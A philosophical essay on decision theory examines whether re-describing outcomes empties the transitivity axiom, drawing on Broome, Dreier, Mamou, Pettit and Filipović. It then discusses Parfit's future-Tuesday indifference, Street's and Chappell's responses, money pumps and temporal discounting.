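Neither remedy settles whether Maurice is rational. Mamou takes the principle of individuation to imply that Maurice's two ways of staying at home are the same outcome, but this follows only if cowardice is not a justifier. As Filipović explains, Broome thinks that Maurice has a justifier if it really is cowardly to stay at home after refusing to go mountaineering. If it isn't, Maurice is merely mistaken about what he would be doing.

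Both remedies give up content neutrality. Suppose a coherent agent prefers being well to being ill. If we replace "well" with "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "ill" with "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" throughout the agent's preferences, the new preferences are just as coherent and satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. But if the two ways of buying a Fiat do not differ in a justifier, the requirement of indifference forbids preferring one to the other, whatever else the agent prefers, while permitting the original preference for being well.

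We can't apply the principle of individuation without deciding which differences are worth caring about, though it may seem more innocent because it concerns only how to list the outcomes before anyone has ranked them. For example, we have to decide this before we can say whether Fiat should appear on Herb's list once or twice. If it appears once, Herb cannot state the preference he claims to have.

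Mamou lays out the argument in steps. Rational preferences must be transitive. Maurice seems rational, but his preferences are not transitive, so we split his outcomes to restore transitivity. If every split is allowed, the transitivity requirement is empty. The only ways to prevent this are to forbid some splits or to require indifference between some outcomes. A moderate Humean can do neither, because she thinks people may prefer anything to anything else if their preferences are consistent. She therefore has to allow every pattern of practical preferences, as the extreme Humean does, and so, in Broome's words, "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

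Even a very weak requirement would stop her from being one. Suppose we required people only to be indifferent between two Fiat shares that differ only in their serial numbers. This would hardly interfere with anyone's life, but we would still be condemning a particular preference for its content. Mamou, who wants to save the moderate position, replies that the theory applies only once we have described everything relevant to the agent, and so does not determine which descriptions are legitimate.

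Broome's argument has force against people who find it incredible that reason places no limits on what people choose, and who turned to the axioms so that they could criticise someone like Herb without telling him what to want. It does not refute extreme Humeans, who can accept that conclusion and treat the emptiness of transitivity as confirming it.

### What counts as a justifier?

Broome's remedies help only to the extent that we can recognise a justifier. Filipović, drawing on José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* (2009), changes Maurice's story to show how hard this can be. Maurice has the same preferences but doesn't worry about cowardice. He knows that if he stayed at home he would watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing so after refusing to visit them. He would not watch anything about Rome, so the feeling arises only when he turns down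 mountaineering.

By definition, feeling silly is a justifier if it makes it rational to prefer one way of staying at home to the other. But we introduced justifiers to determine which preferences are rational, and we now have to know whether this preference is rational before we can say whether feeling silly is a justifier.

Filipović adds that either answer raises a problem. If silliness counts, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred should not, since both are unpleasant feelings that a particular alternative produces. Broome would need a list of the feelings that may rationally influence us. If silliness doesn't count, Maurice can ask why, to be rational, he should ignore something that plainly matters to him and accept an option he likes less.

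Broome can escape the circle by appealing to goodness. In the preface to *Weighing Goods*, he explains that he took techniques economists developed for preferences and applied them to the structure of good. On this approach, a fact is a justifier if it makes an outcome better or worse. We first ask whether staying at home is worse when it is cowardly, and only then whether Maurice may prefer the outcome in which it isn't. The first question does not mention rational preference, so we can try to answer it without already knowing which preferences are rational.

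This gives sensible results in many cases. A car buyer who compares one pair of cars by speed and another by safety has no justifier, because the first car is exactly as fast and as safe whichever car it is compared with. The comparison only changes what she thinks about. Filipović reports that Broome rejects re-individuation in a similar case, on the grounds that an alternative can bring new considerations to mind without changing how good the outcome is. The polite guest does have a justifier, since leaving the host the worse apple is slightly unkind.

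Herb's case depends on details that Filipović leaves open. If he would be miserable every time he remembered that he could have had Volkswagen, then owning Fiat is worse for him after that choice, and Broome could allow the split. If he would soon forget the matter, his hatred gives him no reason to treat the two purchases differently. The same test applies to Maurice's documentary. Filipović suspects that Broome would reject the split there, but has little confidence in this, and complains that we often can't tell whether an outcome's goodness has changed until we have seen whether the preference makes sense. This makes the test hard to apply but not circular, because we can understand the question of whether an hour of feeling silly makes an evening worse even when we are unsure of the answer.

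This answer requires that a person's good not always depend on her preferences. If it did, Herb's preference for one way of buying a Fiat over the other would by itself make the preferred outcome better for him. Every preference would supply its own justifier, and transitivity would again be empty. Broome acknowledges that separating people's good from their preferences makes many economists uneasy because it sounds paternalistic. He replies that merely speaking of a person's good is not paternalistic, and that his approach allows both for cases in which preferences determine that good and for cases in which they do not.

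A larger problem is that we can no longer decide whether someone's preferences are transitive without a theory of what makes outcomes better or worse, which the axioms don't contain. Filipović points out that such a theory will often have to take account of local circumstances. Whether it is cowardly for Maurice to refuse a climb, and how much that matters, may depend on the society he lives in. Two people could then have the same preferences for the same reasons, and one could be rational and the other irrational because they live in different societies.

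It also becomes harder to say why transitivity matters. Many people find it obvious that preferences should be transitive. Filipović finds it much less obvious that they should be transitive under the correct description of the outcomes, when that description may leave out something the agent cares about. Broome answers that transitivity is part of what "better than" means. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C, and the same holds for "taller than". So someone who prefers what she judges to be better will have transitive preferences if her judgments are consistent. Filipović doubts that this is as certain as the law of non-contradiction, and asks why a truth of logic should govern what we choose as well as what we believe. Broome's answer works best for someone who already accepts that we should prefer what is better, which a Humean denies.

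## Humean replies to the emptiness problem

A Humean who wants to keep the axioms has to tell real differences between outcomes from invented ones without relying on a theory of what is good. The obvious way to do this is to look at the agent's own attitudes. Maurice says he minds staying at home when he could have been up a mountain. Staying at home with that option and staying at home without it are different outcomes for him if this is true, but not if he made it up to escape a charge of inconsistency.

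### Dreier's test

Dreier develops this idea in *Rational preference*. Once "home" is split in two, transitivity requires Maurice to prefer "home, having turned down Rome" to mountaineering, a choice that nobody could offer him. Dreier calls such a preference non-practical. Maurice may lack it, in which case his preferences are intransitive even after the split.

To find out, Maurice has to imagine the two situations and compare them. We might ask whether he would rather learn that he will spend the weekend at home after turning down Rome or that he will spend it on a mountain. Filipović grants that people can have such preferences, and notes that Savage's theory already relies on something similar. Savage's agents rank constant acts, which yield the same outcome in every state, although real choices hardly ever include one.

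Some people fail the test, such as the car buyer who compares each pair of cars by a different feature. If we treat car A as a different option depending on which car it is compared with, transitivity requires her to prefer one version of A to the other. But if we ask her, she will presumably say that it is the same car. She is indifferent between the two versions, so she violates transitivity however finely we describe her options. Dreier makes the same point about a Maurice who had not noticed his cycle, or who had noticed it but did not care what the alternative to staying at home was. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin 2021) reports Dreier's view that we cannot make someone rational by crediting her with an unusual preference that she doesn't have.

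Transitivity is therefore no longer empty, and Dreier has not told anyone what to want. However, he has not restored any limit on choices. Whatever someone chooses from each pair of options, some set of non-practical preferences would make her choices coherent. Two people could make the same choices even though only one of them is rational. Dreier accepts this and holds that the rationality of an action depends on the preferences behind it, and that the rationality of those preferences depends on the agent's other preferences.

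The test also requires access to preferences that never show up in behavior, so it is of no use to anyone who takes preferences to be patterns of choice. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, describes this interpretation as still common in economics.

Even if preferences are mental states, we may struggle to discover them. Baccelli and Mongin ask separately whether the agent can distinguish the outcomes as the theorist does and whether she ranks them as the theorist supposes. A guest who takes the smaller apple can easily tell us that he was being polite. Asking someone with the Allais preferences whether winning nothing under option A is a different outcome from winning nothing under option C is much less useful, because the theorist invented that distinction and she may not understand it. She might say that she would have regretted turning down a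 certain $2,400. But she may also regret missing $2,500 if she takes the $2,400 and one of tickets 2 to 34 comes up. We can't tell from her answer which outcomes to split, or whether B would still rank above A once we had counted all her regrets.

### Mauricette and Alanis

Mamou argues that Dreier's test gives the wrong results, and invents two more travellers to show it. One of them, Mauricette, chooses mountaineering over home because she loves skiing, and Rome over mountaineering because she loves the city. But she chooses home over Rome, because she gets homesick if she goes to Italy, her country's historical rival, when she could have stayed home. Her choices form the same cycle as Maurice's, and her explanation is about as good as his. Yet nothing suggests that she prefers "home, having turned down Rome" to mountaineering. Mamou concludes that a person can be rational without having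 the preference Dreier looks for.

Alanis is like Mauricette except that she has this preference. She loves skiing, but not as much as she enjoys the relief of being at home when she could have been homesick in Rome. She passes the test, but for the wrong reason, since her cycle comes from how she feels about going to Rome. Mamou concludes that having the preference is not enough either.

These examples refute a test that always splits "home". Mauricette's story gives us a reason to split "Rome" instead:

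Rome, having turned down mountaineering ≻ mountaineering ≻ home ≻ Rome, having turned down home.

Transitivity now requires her to prefer "Rome, having turned down mountaineering" to home. This is easy to believe, because she loves Rome when it doesn't make her homesick. Alanis needs both splits, but she can be coherent too. For example, she could rank the five outcomes as follows:

Suppose an agent ranks five outcomes, from most to least preferred: going to Rome after turning down mountaineering, staying home after turning down Rome, going mountaineering, staying home after turning down mountaineering, and going to Rome after turning down staying home.

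Mamou anticipates that Dreier might broaden the test in this way, and objects that agents would then have to check far too many preferences. If we count each of the three options as a different outcome depending on which alternative was available, we get six outcomes and fifteen pairs, of which only three are choices an agent could actually face. Ten options would give ninety outcomes and 4,005 pairs, of which 45 are real choices. Mamou also thinks the test unfairly shifts the burden of proof. An experimenter who accuses Maurice of inconsistency should have to explain what is wrong with his description, instead of making him defend it by answering questions about impossible choices.

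The axioms require people's preferences to fit together, but they don't require people to check that they do. The number of pairs therefore matters less than it would if checking were required. Someone can have consistent beliefs without having compared every belief with every other, and the same is true of preferences.

However, people probably lack most of these preferences. Under Jeffrey's weaker version of completeness, Maurice only needs to be able to fill the gaps coherently. He can always do so in a way that makes his order transitive, and so can anyone else with a cycle. People therefore fail Dreier's test only if they have a view that conflicts with the order, such as the car buyer's indifference between two descriptions of the same car. A Humean who wants the test to rule out more people has to insist on completeness for choices that nobody could ever face.

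### Can Herb pass?

Filipović objects that the test is too weak, because Herb could pass it. Herb thinks Fiat is a good buy when the alternative is Renault, so he plausibly prefers "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" both to Volkswagen and to "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen". We can stipulate these preferences even if they seem far-fetched, since a theory of ideal rationality should also cover strange agents. Filipović argues that adding preferences Herb can never act on doesn't make his choices less circular, and that we could add such preferences to any cycle.

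But Herb's only objective is a high return. Suppose we ask him to compare two Fiat shares that pay the same dividend, one he bought instead of Renault and one he bought instead of Volkswagen. If he says they are equally good, he fails Dreier's test. If he prefers the first share, a high return isn't his only objective, because he also cares about how he came to own it.

This leaves the case in which Herb really does care which share he turned down. Dreier has to call this Herb coherent, and a Humean should be willing to do so. Under Broome's remedies, he would be irrational if the difference between the shares were not worth caring about, but Dreier thinks that such limits on what people may care about make rationality too demanding. Anyone who is certain that this Herb is irrational has a reason to doubt Humeanism, but not to think that Dreier's version of transitivity is empty.

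Baccelli and Mongin object instead that a redescription can protect an axiom by making it uninformative. Once winning nothing with regret is a separate outcome, independence allows the Allais preferences but does not help explain them. They would prefer an axiom under which choosing B over A implies choosing C over D.

They therefore use decision theory to develop and test redescriptions. When they apply existing theories of regret and disappointment to the Allais case, they can either keep the axiom or reproduce the preferences, but not both. They have more success with the Ellsberg paradox, which concerns bets with unknown probabilities, though there they redescribe the states as well as the outcomes. Dreier does better with transitivity, because on his view Maurice's preference order implies further preferences that Maurice might turn out not to have.

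### Mamou's relevance condition

Mamou's own defence of the moderate Humean starts from an assumption we make whenever we write down a decision problem. Suppose a textbook problem is about which bet you would choose on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn, and the only outcomes listed are sums of money. This assumes that you don't also care about the colour for its own sake. If you did, the outcomes would have to include it. Mamou calls this the relevance claim: a description of a decision problem already contains everything that matters to the agent.

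Without this assumption, it would be hard to give anyone advice, since the description might leave out what she cares about. We also could never show that someone was inconsistent, because she could always say that the description had left out something that mattered to her. Mamou illustrates this with an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a disease threatens to kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will save 200 to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. But when the same programmes are described in terms of deaths, most people prefer the gamble to the certain death of 400. We can call them inconsistent only if we assume that they see no relevant difference between being saved and not dying.

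The relevance claim prevents Maurice from changing his description when it suits him. Either the alternative matters to him or it doesn't, so the list with three outcomes and the list with four can't both be right. He is irrational if three outcomes capture everything he cares about, but his preferences are transitive if he needs four. Mamou thinks we can't use decision theory to determine which list is correct. We can sometimes use it to show that a detail makes no difference, as when the temperature of the room is the same whatever the agent does, but we can't use it to show that a description has left something out. We would need a separate theory of representation for that, and we would apply it before decision theory.

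Mamou rejects Broome's claim that a moderate Humean must allow every way of splitting outcomes. On Mamou's view, moderate Humeanism concerns what rationality requires once the outcomes have been described, so it neither allows nor forbids any way of splitting them.

Jeffrey's theory doesn't settle which description of his options Maurice should use, even though its averaging rule gives the same answer however we divide the possibilities. Suppose Maurice gives staying at home without cowardice a value of 4, Rome 3, mountaineering 2 and staying at home as a coward 1. If he thinks it equally likely that staying at home will be cowardly or not, "home" has a value of (0.5 × 4) + (0.5 × 1) = 2.5. This ranks it between Rome and mountaineering, so there is no cycle. But Maurice never has to average the two values, because he always knows what he is turning down. Mamou argues that rationality doesn't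 require him to ignore this knowledge and evaluate "home" without it.

The relevance claim stops people from inventing new outcomes after being caught in a cycle, but it doesn't by itself solve the emptiness problem. Filipović points out that Herb finds it very relevant whether he is turning down Renault or Volkswagen, so his description would have distinguished the two Fiat purchases from the start. An agent's interests determine both how she divides up outcomes and how she ranks them. If she ranks Fiat in two different places, she usually has a reason, and that reason also counts as a relevant difference.

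Whether Mamou's view stays neutral depends on a theory of representation that nobody has yet supplied. If some of the things Herb cares about are irrelevant under that theory, it restricts the content of his preferences, just as Broome does. Mamou concedes that an argument against Humeanism might succeed at this earlier stage. If the theory only describes what Herb cares about, it stays neutral, but we still face Dreier's question of whether he really cares.

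Mamou suspects that caring about something and finding it relevant may be attitudes distinct from belief and desire. We could then criticise a description of an outcome for including something that the agent ranks but doesn't care about. But we would need to know even more about her mind than Dreier's test requires, because her preferences alone, practical or not, would no longer settle which outcomes to distinguish.

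### Pettit on properties

Philip Pettit argued in 1991 that decision theory can't tell us which outcomes are the same. Mamou explains Pettit's view with the example of John, who wants to go to the cinema but knows that this will disappoint his mother, who wants to spend time with him. John both wants and does not want to go. Pettit thinks this makes sense because people are moved by the properties of a prospect rather than by the prospect as a whole. A theory that mentions only John's attitudes to prospects doesn't explain how the film and his mother's disappointment each affect him.

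Pettit concludes that we should identify outcomes by their properties, and that to do so we need folk psychology, our everyday practice of explaining people's actions by what they believe and want. Buchak turns this into the rule that two outcomes are distinct if and only if they differ in properties that the agent desires or wants to avoid. In an example of Sen's, someone would accept an invitation to tea at an acquaintance's home, but would decline if the host offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The tea is the same, but the visit now has a property that she wants to avoid, because she has learned something alarming about her host.

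The economist Kelvin Lancaster had a similar idea about consumer goods in 1966. Dietrich and List cite both Lancaster and Pettit in their formal work on preferences that depend on the options' properties.

Baccelli and Mongin doubt that Buchak's rule differs much from Dreier's test, since the properties an agent likes or dislikes are her reasons for her preferences. The rule also needs some restriction, because "bought when Volkswagen was available" is a property too, and Herb hates it in a Fiat.

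Properties do give us a better way to check what people say about themselves. If Maurice hates being a coward, we would expect this to affect his decisions about whether to swim in a cold lake or complain to his boss. If it never does, we have some reason to doubt his explanation. Herb's dislike of having a Fiat when he could have had a Volkswagen gives us nothing similar to look for. His explanation is therefore hard to check, but it could still be true, and if he really has the dislike, his preferences are coherent.

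Pettit's view therefore removes about as much of the emptiness as Dreier's does, and it is neutral as long as people can desire any property. It would stop being neutral if folk psychology ruled out attributing certain desires to people however they behaved. Mamou agrees with Pettit that decision theory is incomplete, but finds no real argument that folk psychology must complete it.

Roberto Fumagalli (2020) also defends decision theory against the charge that splitting outcomes makes it trivial, both as an account of how people choose and of how they should choose. Filipović sees little difference between Fumagalli's answers about how people should choose and those of Broome or Mamou. If that is right, a Humean gains nothing new from them, because limits like Broome's would give up neutrality and an appeal to everything the agent finds relevant would not rule out the caring Herb.

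### Filipović's alternative

Filipović thinks all these attempts face the same dilemma. If the agent's interests determine which splits are legitimate, the axioms permit far too much. If something else determines it, we need a further theory to explain why she should ignore a difference that matters to her, and rationality is no longer just consistency. Filipović therefore refuses to split outcomes by their alternatives and accepts that Maurice can rationally violate transitivity.

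On this proposal, an outcome is something a person can choose, exchange and end up with regardless of what else was on offer. Stolen money and money received as a gift can still be different outcomes, because the difference doesn't depend on what the person turned down. Maurice's fear of looking like a coward explains why he ranks the outcomes as he does, but it is not part of any outcome.

To explain when such violations are rational, Filipović draws on the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who holds that the best way to decide depends on the environment. A rule is rational if it does better than the alternatives in accuracy, frugality and efficiency. In some environments the best rule may be to take the first acceptable option, which requires no transitive ranking. Filipović does not say exactly where transitivity applies and leaves that to further work.

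This reply removes the emptiness, since both Maurice and Herb now violate an axiom. It also requires less access to the agent's mind than the other replies, because we need only know how she ranks things someone could actually offer her. But theorists also split outcomes to defend independence and continuity, so Filipović expects those axioms to lose their universal status too. If we instead weakened every axiom until it had no counterexamples, the resulting theory would have very little content.

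The proposal also abandons Savage's requirement that outcomes include everything the agent cares about. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz criticises economists for a similar restriction, under which people can prefer an apple to a banana but cannot care about what is left for anyone else. He argues that the resulting utility functions often misrepresent people's values, though he knows of no good solution to the problem of describing options.

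Herb's case is especially hard for a moderate Humean, who hoped to call him irrational simply because his preferences did not fit together. On Filipović's view, she can do so only if buying shares is an environment in which transitive preferences do better, and she then has to say what "better" means. She could measure success by Herb's own preferences, but she would have to decide what to do when they change with the alternatives. If she measures it by his returns instead, she can criticise him for losing money only if money is what he wants.

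## Coherent but irrational: the case of future-Tuesday indifference

Whether Herb's preferences are coherent depends on how we describe his options, so he is a poor test of whether a coherent person can be irrational. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) gives a better example of a man who cares about all his future pleasures and pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. Parfit calls his attitude future-Tuesday indifference.

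The man has made no mistake about the facts. He knows that the operation will hurt far more on Tuesday, that he himself will feel the pain, and that Tuesday is only a name in a conventional calendar. He also has no other belief that might support his choice, such as that suffering on a Tuesday brings good luck. Hume allowed us to criticise a passion only when it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose the wrong means, and the man's preference does neither. Parfit still thinks the man is irrational, since he prefers the worse of two pains only because it will come on a Tuesday, which is no reason to prefer it.

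### Parfit's argument

Parfit answers Hume by pointing out that we have reasons for acting as well as for believing. When someone helps a stranger, her reason is usually that the stranger needs help, not that she wants to help him. If our reasons usually lie in the features of what we want, someone could want a thing that has no feature worth wanting, and Parfit thinks such a desire is irrational. He uses "irrational" broadly, for any desire open to rational criticism, and allows that the criticism comes in degrees.

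This leaves people free to want many odd things. Nobody is irrational for loving cold showers, or for hating the squeak of chalk but not minding very similar squeaks. Parfit borrows an example from Thomas Nagel, the whim of wanting there to be parsley on the moon, and calls it an excellent whim. Even someone who chooses the worse of two pains may be rational if he regards it as a penance or hopes it will toughen him, but the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays has no such explanation.

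Parfit offers examples closer to ordinary life for those who find this one too bizarre to discuss. One man cares equally about every day of the coming year and half as much about every day after it. He would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now. Another gives generously to flood victims who live within a mile of his home, but cares little about victims a quarter of a mile further out. Parfit objects that these men draw an arbitrary line and care much less about suffering beyond it, although the suffering itself is no different. He does not assume that it is irrational to care more about the near future or about one's neighbours, as many people do.

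The example belongs to a larger dispute about where reasons come from. Parfit's *Rationality and Reasons* (2001) distinguishes desire-based theories, on which our desires or aims provide all our practical reasons, from value-based theories, on which facts about what is worth achieving provide them. His *On What Matters* (2011) attacks desire-based theories, which it calls subjective, with an argument that he thought decisive and that does not depend on the day of the week. David Sobel's *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* (2011) calls it the Agony Argument. According to this argument, we all have reasons now to avoid future agony. Subjective theories cannot account for these reasons, because a person might not care now about her future agony, so we should reject those theories.

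Its conclusion is about reasons, whereas the verdict on the Tuesday man is about rationality. These can differ: in an example from Parfit's 2001 paper, someone who falsely believes his hotel is on fire may be rational to jump into the canal, though he has no reason to. But Parfit thinks the two agree when a person knows the relevant facts. The Tuesday man knows them, so on this view, if the day gives him no reason to prefer the agony, his preference is irrational.

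### The man's preferences obey the axioms

We can write the man's attitude as a formula. Let p be the intensity of his pain on a given day, and w the weight he gives to that day. The total disutility of a possible future is

D = Σ w(day) × p(day),

where w is 0 for future Tuesdays and 1 for every other day. A pain of 100 on Tuesday has a disutility of 0, and a pain of 10 on Wednesday has a disutility of 10, so he prefers the pain of 100.

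Suppose he prefers lotteries with lower expected disutility. He then maximises the expected value of −D, so he satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, as does anyone who ranks lotteries by the expected value of numbers assigned to their outcomes. His choices can still look fanatical, because he would accept certain agony on Tuesday to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pinprick on Wednesday.

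The man who gives Tuesday's pain zero weight is coherent, but a slightly more sensible man who uses it to break ties is not. This second man avoids pain on Tuesday whenever doing so makes his other days no worse. He violates continuity because he gives the other days absolute priority, like the agent who would not risk a life for any number of paperclips.

This result doesn't require splitting any outcomes. An operation on Tuesday and an operation on Wednesday are different outcomes even on Filipović's strict view, since a patient can have either one regardless of what else the hospital offered. Under Broome's requirement of indifference, however, the man would be irrational. If the day is not a justifier, he must be indifferent between a pain of 100 on Tuesday and a pain of 100 on Wednesday. He prefers a pain of 10 on Wednesday to a pain of 100 on Wednesday, so by transitivity he must also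 prefer it to a pain of 100 on Tuesday, and he doesn't. But this argument needs the premise that the day makes no difference worth caring about, which Parfit and Broome can supply but which doesn't follow from the axioms.

### What happens on Tuesday

The axioms apply to a person's preferences at one time. They don't restrict how his preferences on Monday should relate to his preferences on Tuesday, and the man's preferences may change overnight. In Parfit's description, throughout every Tuesday he cares in the normal way about what is happening to him. The weight he gives to Tuesday is therefore 0 on Monday and 1 by Tuesday morning.

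This can cost him money. Suppose that his operation is due on Wednesday, when it will cause 10 units of pain, and that losing a dollar is as bad for him as one unit of pain. On Monday the hospital offers to move the operation to Tuesday, when it will cause 100 units of pain, for a fee of $5. On Tuesday morning it offers to move the operation back for $20. The table shows the disutility of his options for each of two ways he might feel on Tuesday.

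| | Leave the operation where it is | Pay to move it |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
| Tuesday, if he now cares about that day's pain | 100 | 20 + 10 = 30 |
| Tuesday, if he still doesn't care | 0 | 20 + 10 = 30 |

If he cares about the pain once Tuesday arrives, he pays both times and has the operation on Wednesday, as first planned, but has lost $25. This is a money pump, a series of offers that leads someone to pay for what he could have kept for free.

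His preferences lack dynamic consistency. An agent is dynamically consistent if, whenever it prefers a plan for some later time, it still prefers that plan when the time comes, provided it has learned nothing new. The man's preferences change between Monday and Tuesday even though he learns nothing new. The man who cares half as much about pain more than a year away has the same problem. Two months after he chooses the three weeks of pain over the two, both ordeals are less than a year away, and he wishes he had chosen the shorter one.

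A man who knows himself well can avoid the loss, though foresight doesn't bring his preferences into line. If he foresees on Monday that he will pay to undo the change, he will expect a total disutility of 5 + 20 + 10 = 35 instead of 10, and he will refuse the first offer. Alternatively, he might pay the hospital another $3 on Monday to make the new date final. By Monday's standards this is better, since his total is only 8, but on Tuesday he will be in agony with no way out.

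We might call this version of the man irrational simply because he works against himself. A person need not be irrational to buy a season ticket and later pay to get rid of it because football has begun to bore her. But the Tuesday man's preferences change every week, for no new reason and on a schedule he could predict. If that is a failing, it is a structural one that doesn't depend on Tuesdays or pain. We could make the same complaint about a man who longs for opera tickets every Monday and pays to return them every Tuesday.

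Even a subjectivist can criticise the man with future-Tuesday indifference. Sobel accepts the first premise of the Agony Argument, but he thinks a subjectivist can explain why future agony gives us reasons now. *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* (Yonatan Shemmer, 2020) describes his proposal that if we will later have a reason to get something, we have a reason now to help bring it about. Being in agony involves disliking that state, and Sobel counts this dislike as a kind of desire. The man will therefore have a reason on Tuesday to escape his pain, so he already has a reason on Monday to help bring that about.

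Shemmer doubts that a subjectivist is entitled to this principle. A scholar may know that she will one day lose all her intellectual interests and live only to get rich. Sobel's principle gives her a reason to start helping her future self make money, even though she sees nothing attractive in that life. Sobel defends the principle on the ground that it serves the agent's own concerns. Shemmer replies that this assumes what Sobel needs to prove, that a person's future concerns count among those she should serve now.

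Now suppose that the man's indifference lasts through Tuesday. As the bottom row of the table shows, he leaves the operation where it is. He has paid $5 to make his pain ten times worse, and on every day of the week he thinks the money was well spent. He never reverses a decision, so nobody can take his money by offering to undo one. His preferences are consistent both at any one time and over time, so if he is irrational, it must be because of what he prefers.

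### Street's defence

Sharon Street defended the man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference: Ideally Coherent Eccentrics and the Contingency of What Matters* (2009). Shemmer counts her among the subjectivists who think that a person's reasons can ultimately come only from that person's present desires. On this view, a coherent man who has no desire to avoid pain on Tuesdays has no reason to avoid it, so Street needs to explain why he strikes most people as irrational. She answers that they have not imagined him in enough detail.

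Richard Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) sets out Street's argument. Street first considers the man whose preferences change at midnight. His selves on different days work against each other. The earlier ones arrange for the agony to fall on Tuesday to spare themselves something milder later in the week, and the Tuesday self tries to undo the arrangement. It is almost as if a different agent took over his body once a week. We may well feel that something has gone badly wrong here, but the conflict between the selves could explain that feeling, and we might even think that the earlier selves are wronging the Tuesday one.

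Street then turns to a man called Indy, whose indifference never lapses. Every Tuesday, perhaps because of some bizarre evolutionary history, he becomes detached from his pain, as a Buddhist monk might from the heat of hot coals. He feels the pain but remains calm, so he doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way. He is just as untroubled when he looks forward to a painful Tuesday or back on one. Once we picture Indy like this, we can understand him, strange as he is, and his choice of Tuesday for the operation no longer seems irrational.

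Chappell agrees that Indy is reasonable, but denies that he is indifferent to Tuesdays in the sense that matters. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon with no way to tell the time, he might notice one day that he had stopped minding his pain, and work out that it must be Tuesday. His indifference comes before his belief about the day. He also has an ordinary reason to schedule operations for Tuesdays, because they will cause him the least suffering then.

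The formula for disutility allows two descriptions of Indy. In the first, he has a pain of 100 on Tuesday and gives it a weight of 0. In the second, he gives every day a weight of 1, but his level of suffering falls to 0 on Tuesdays. On either description, he will choose Tuesday for the operation. Only the first would make him like Parfit's man, but Street's story about detachment supports the second.

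Chappell therefore proposes a third version. This man's psychology is the same all week, and his preferences refer to Tuesday as such. If he mistakenly thinks it is Wednesday, his pain feels as agonising as it would on any other day. To separate him from Indy, Chappell imagines an experience machine, which can give someone any experience. Each man must choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. The machine guarantees that the Tuesday experience will be as bad as it would be on another day, if necessary by making the victim believe it is Wednesday so that he cannot detach himself.

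If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he is sane, but he cared about Tuesday suffering all along and had never had to face any. If he chooses the intense suffering, he is genuinely indifferent to suffering on future Tuesdays, and we can no longer excuse him on the grounds that he won't really suffer. Chappell concludes that genuine future-Tuesday indifference seems as irrational as ever.

Street could accept that Indy would choose the intense suffering and insist that he is merely stranger than we thought. Nothing in the axioms prevents this. The victim will beg for the machine to stop, but only because he has the day wrong, and when he learns the truth he will approve of his choice. He is coherent, dynamically consistent and, when he chooses, fully informed. Yet Street's defence worked by making the man intelligible, and what made him intelligible was that he would not suffer much. Without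 that, she has to rely on the general theory that reasons depend on desires, which is the theory Parfit's example was meant to test. (A Humean might also doubt that anything a person did could show that he had such a preference, but that is a question about interpretation.)

Chappell's reply also has a drawback, because the man becomes less like anyone we have ever had to judge as we rule out each ordinary explanation for his choice.

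### Caring more about the near future

Real people do care more about some times than others. The most familiar example is what Parfit calls the bias towards the near. Someone with this bias may put off a visit to the dentist even though they know the delay will make the treatment hurt more. In *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), he says that future-Tuesday indifference is like this bias but more obviously arbitrary. In both cases, the greater severity of a pain is a reason not to choose it, and its date is irrelevant, because a later pain is no less painful and no less one's own.

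Economists model the attitude by discounting, or giving less weight to pains and pleasures the further off they are. Whether a discounter is dynamically consistent depends on how the weights decline. Suppose a patient can have a treatment on one day, with a pain of 10, or on the next, with a pain of 15. She gives a pain n days away a weight of 1/(1 + n). Ten days before the earlier date, the two pains count as 10/11, or about 0.91, and 15/12, or 1.25, so she plans to have the treatment early. When the day arrives, they count as 10 and 7.5, so she puts it off, as many people do.

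Now suppose that the weight halves with each day of delay. The later pain always counts for three quarters as much as the earlier one, whether both are ten days away or one is due this afternoon, so the patient prefers to wait and never changes her mind. Economists call discounting exponential when the weights fall by the same proportion in every period. An exponential discounter will not reverse her preferences merely because time has passed, which protects her against one kind of money pump. But she may still choose far more pain than she needs to. If each day of delay made the treatment 50% more painful, she would prefer a pain of about 577 in ten days to a pain of 10 today, and she would stand by that choice throughout the ten days.

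So discounters, like the Tuesday men, fail a test of consistency over time only if they change their minds, however much they neglect the future. Anyone who thinks the exponential discounter is irrational must say that she, like the man who ignores every Tuesday, has the wrong preferences.

Many philosophers are ready to say this. *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future* notes that John Rawls and Henry Sidgwick, despite their many disagreements, both held that rationality requires impartial concern for all parts of one's life. Callie Phillips (2021), in *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable*, observes that economists and psychologists are less willing to condemn future-bias because they are more likely to think that only structural constraints determine whether preferences are rational.

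It is hard to tell from behaviour how strong the bias is. Phillips discusses the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which researchers offered children one marshmallow at once or two if they waited fifteen minutes. People often describe the children who didn't wait as biased towards the near. But some of them may have doubted that the second marshmallow would appear, especially if they came from poor homes, and it can be rational to prefer one certain marshmallow to two uncertain ones. We can also underestimate the bias. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, imagines someone who gives half as much weight to anything a year away, and who can have a painful treatment today or one in a year that would hurt half as much. He ought to wait, since he now cares about the later pain only a quarter as much. Yet he may have the treatment today because he dreads spending a year anticipating it.

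Parfit thinks the bias is harder to reject than philosophers supposed. Many of them hold that a person may rationally care more about herself than about strangers, but must care equally about every part of her own life. Parfit replies that "I" and "now" work in similar ways. "I" picks out a person and "now" picks out a time, both from the point of view of whoever is deciding what to do. If a person may give special weight to a pain because it is hers, we need an explanation of why she may not give special weight to it because it is happening now. This argument doesn't help the man who ignores Tuesdays, because whether a day is a Tuesday doesn't depend on the point of view of the person deciding.

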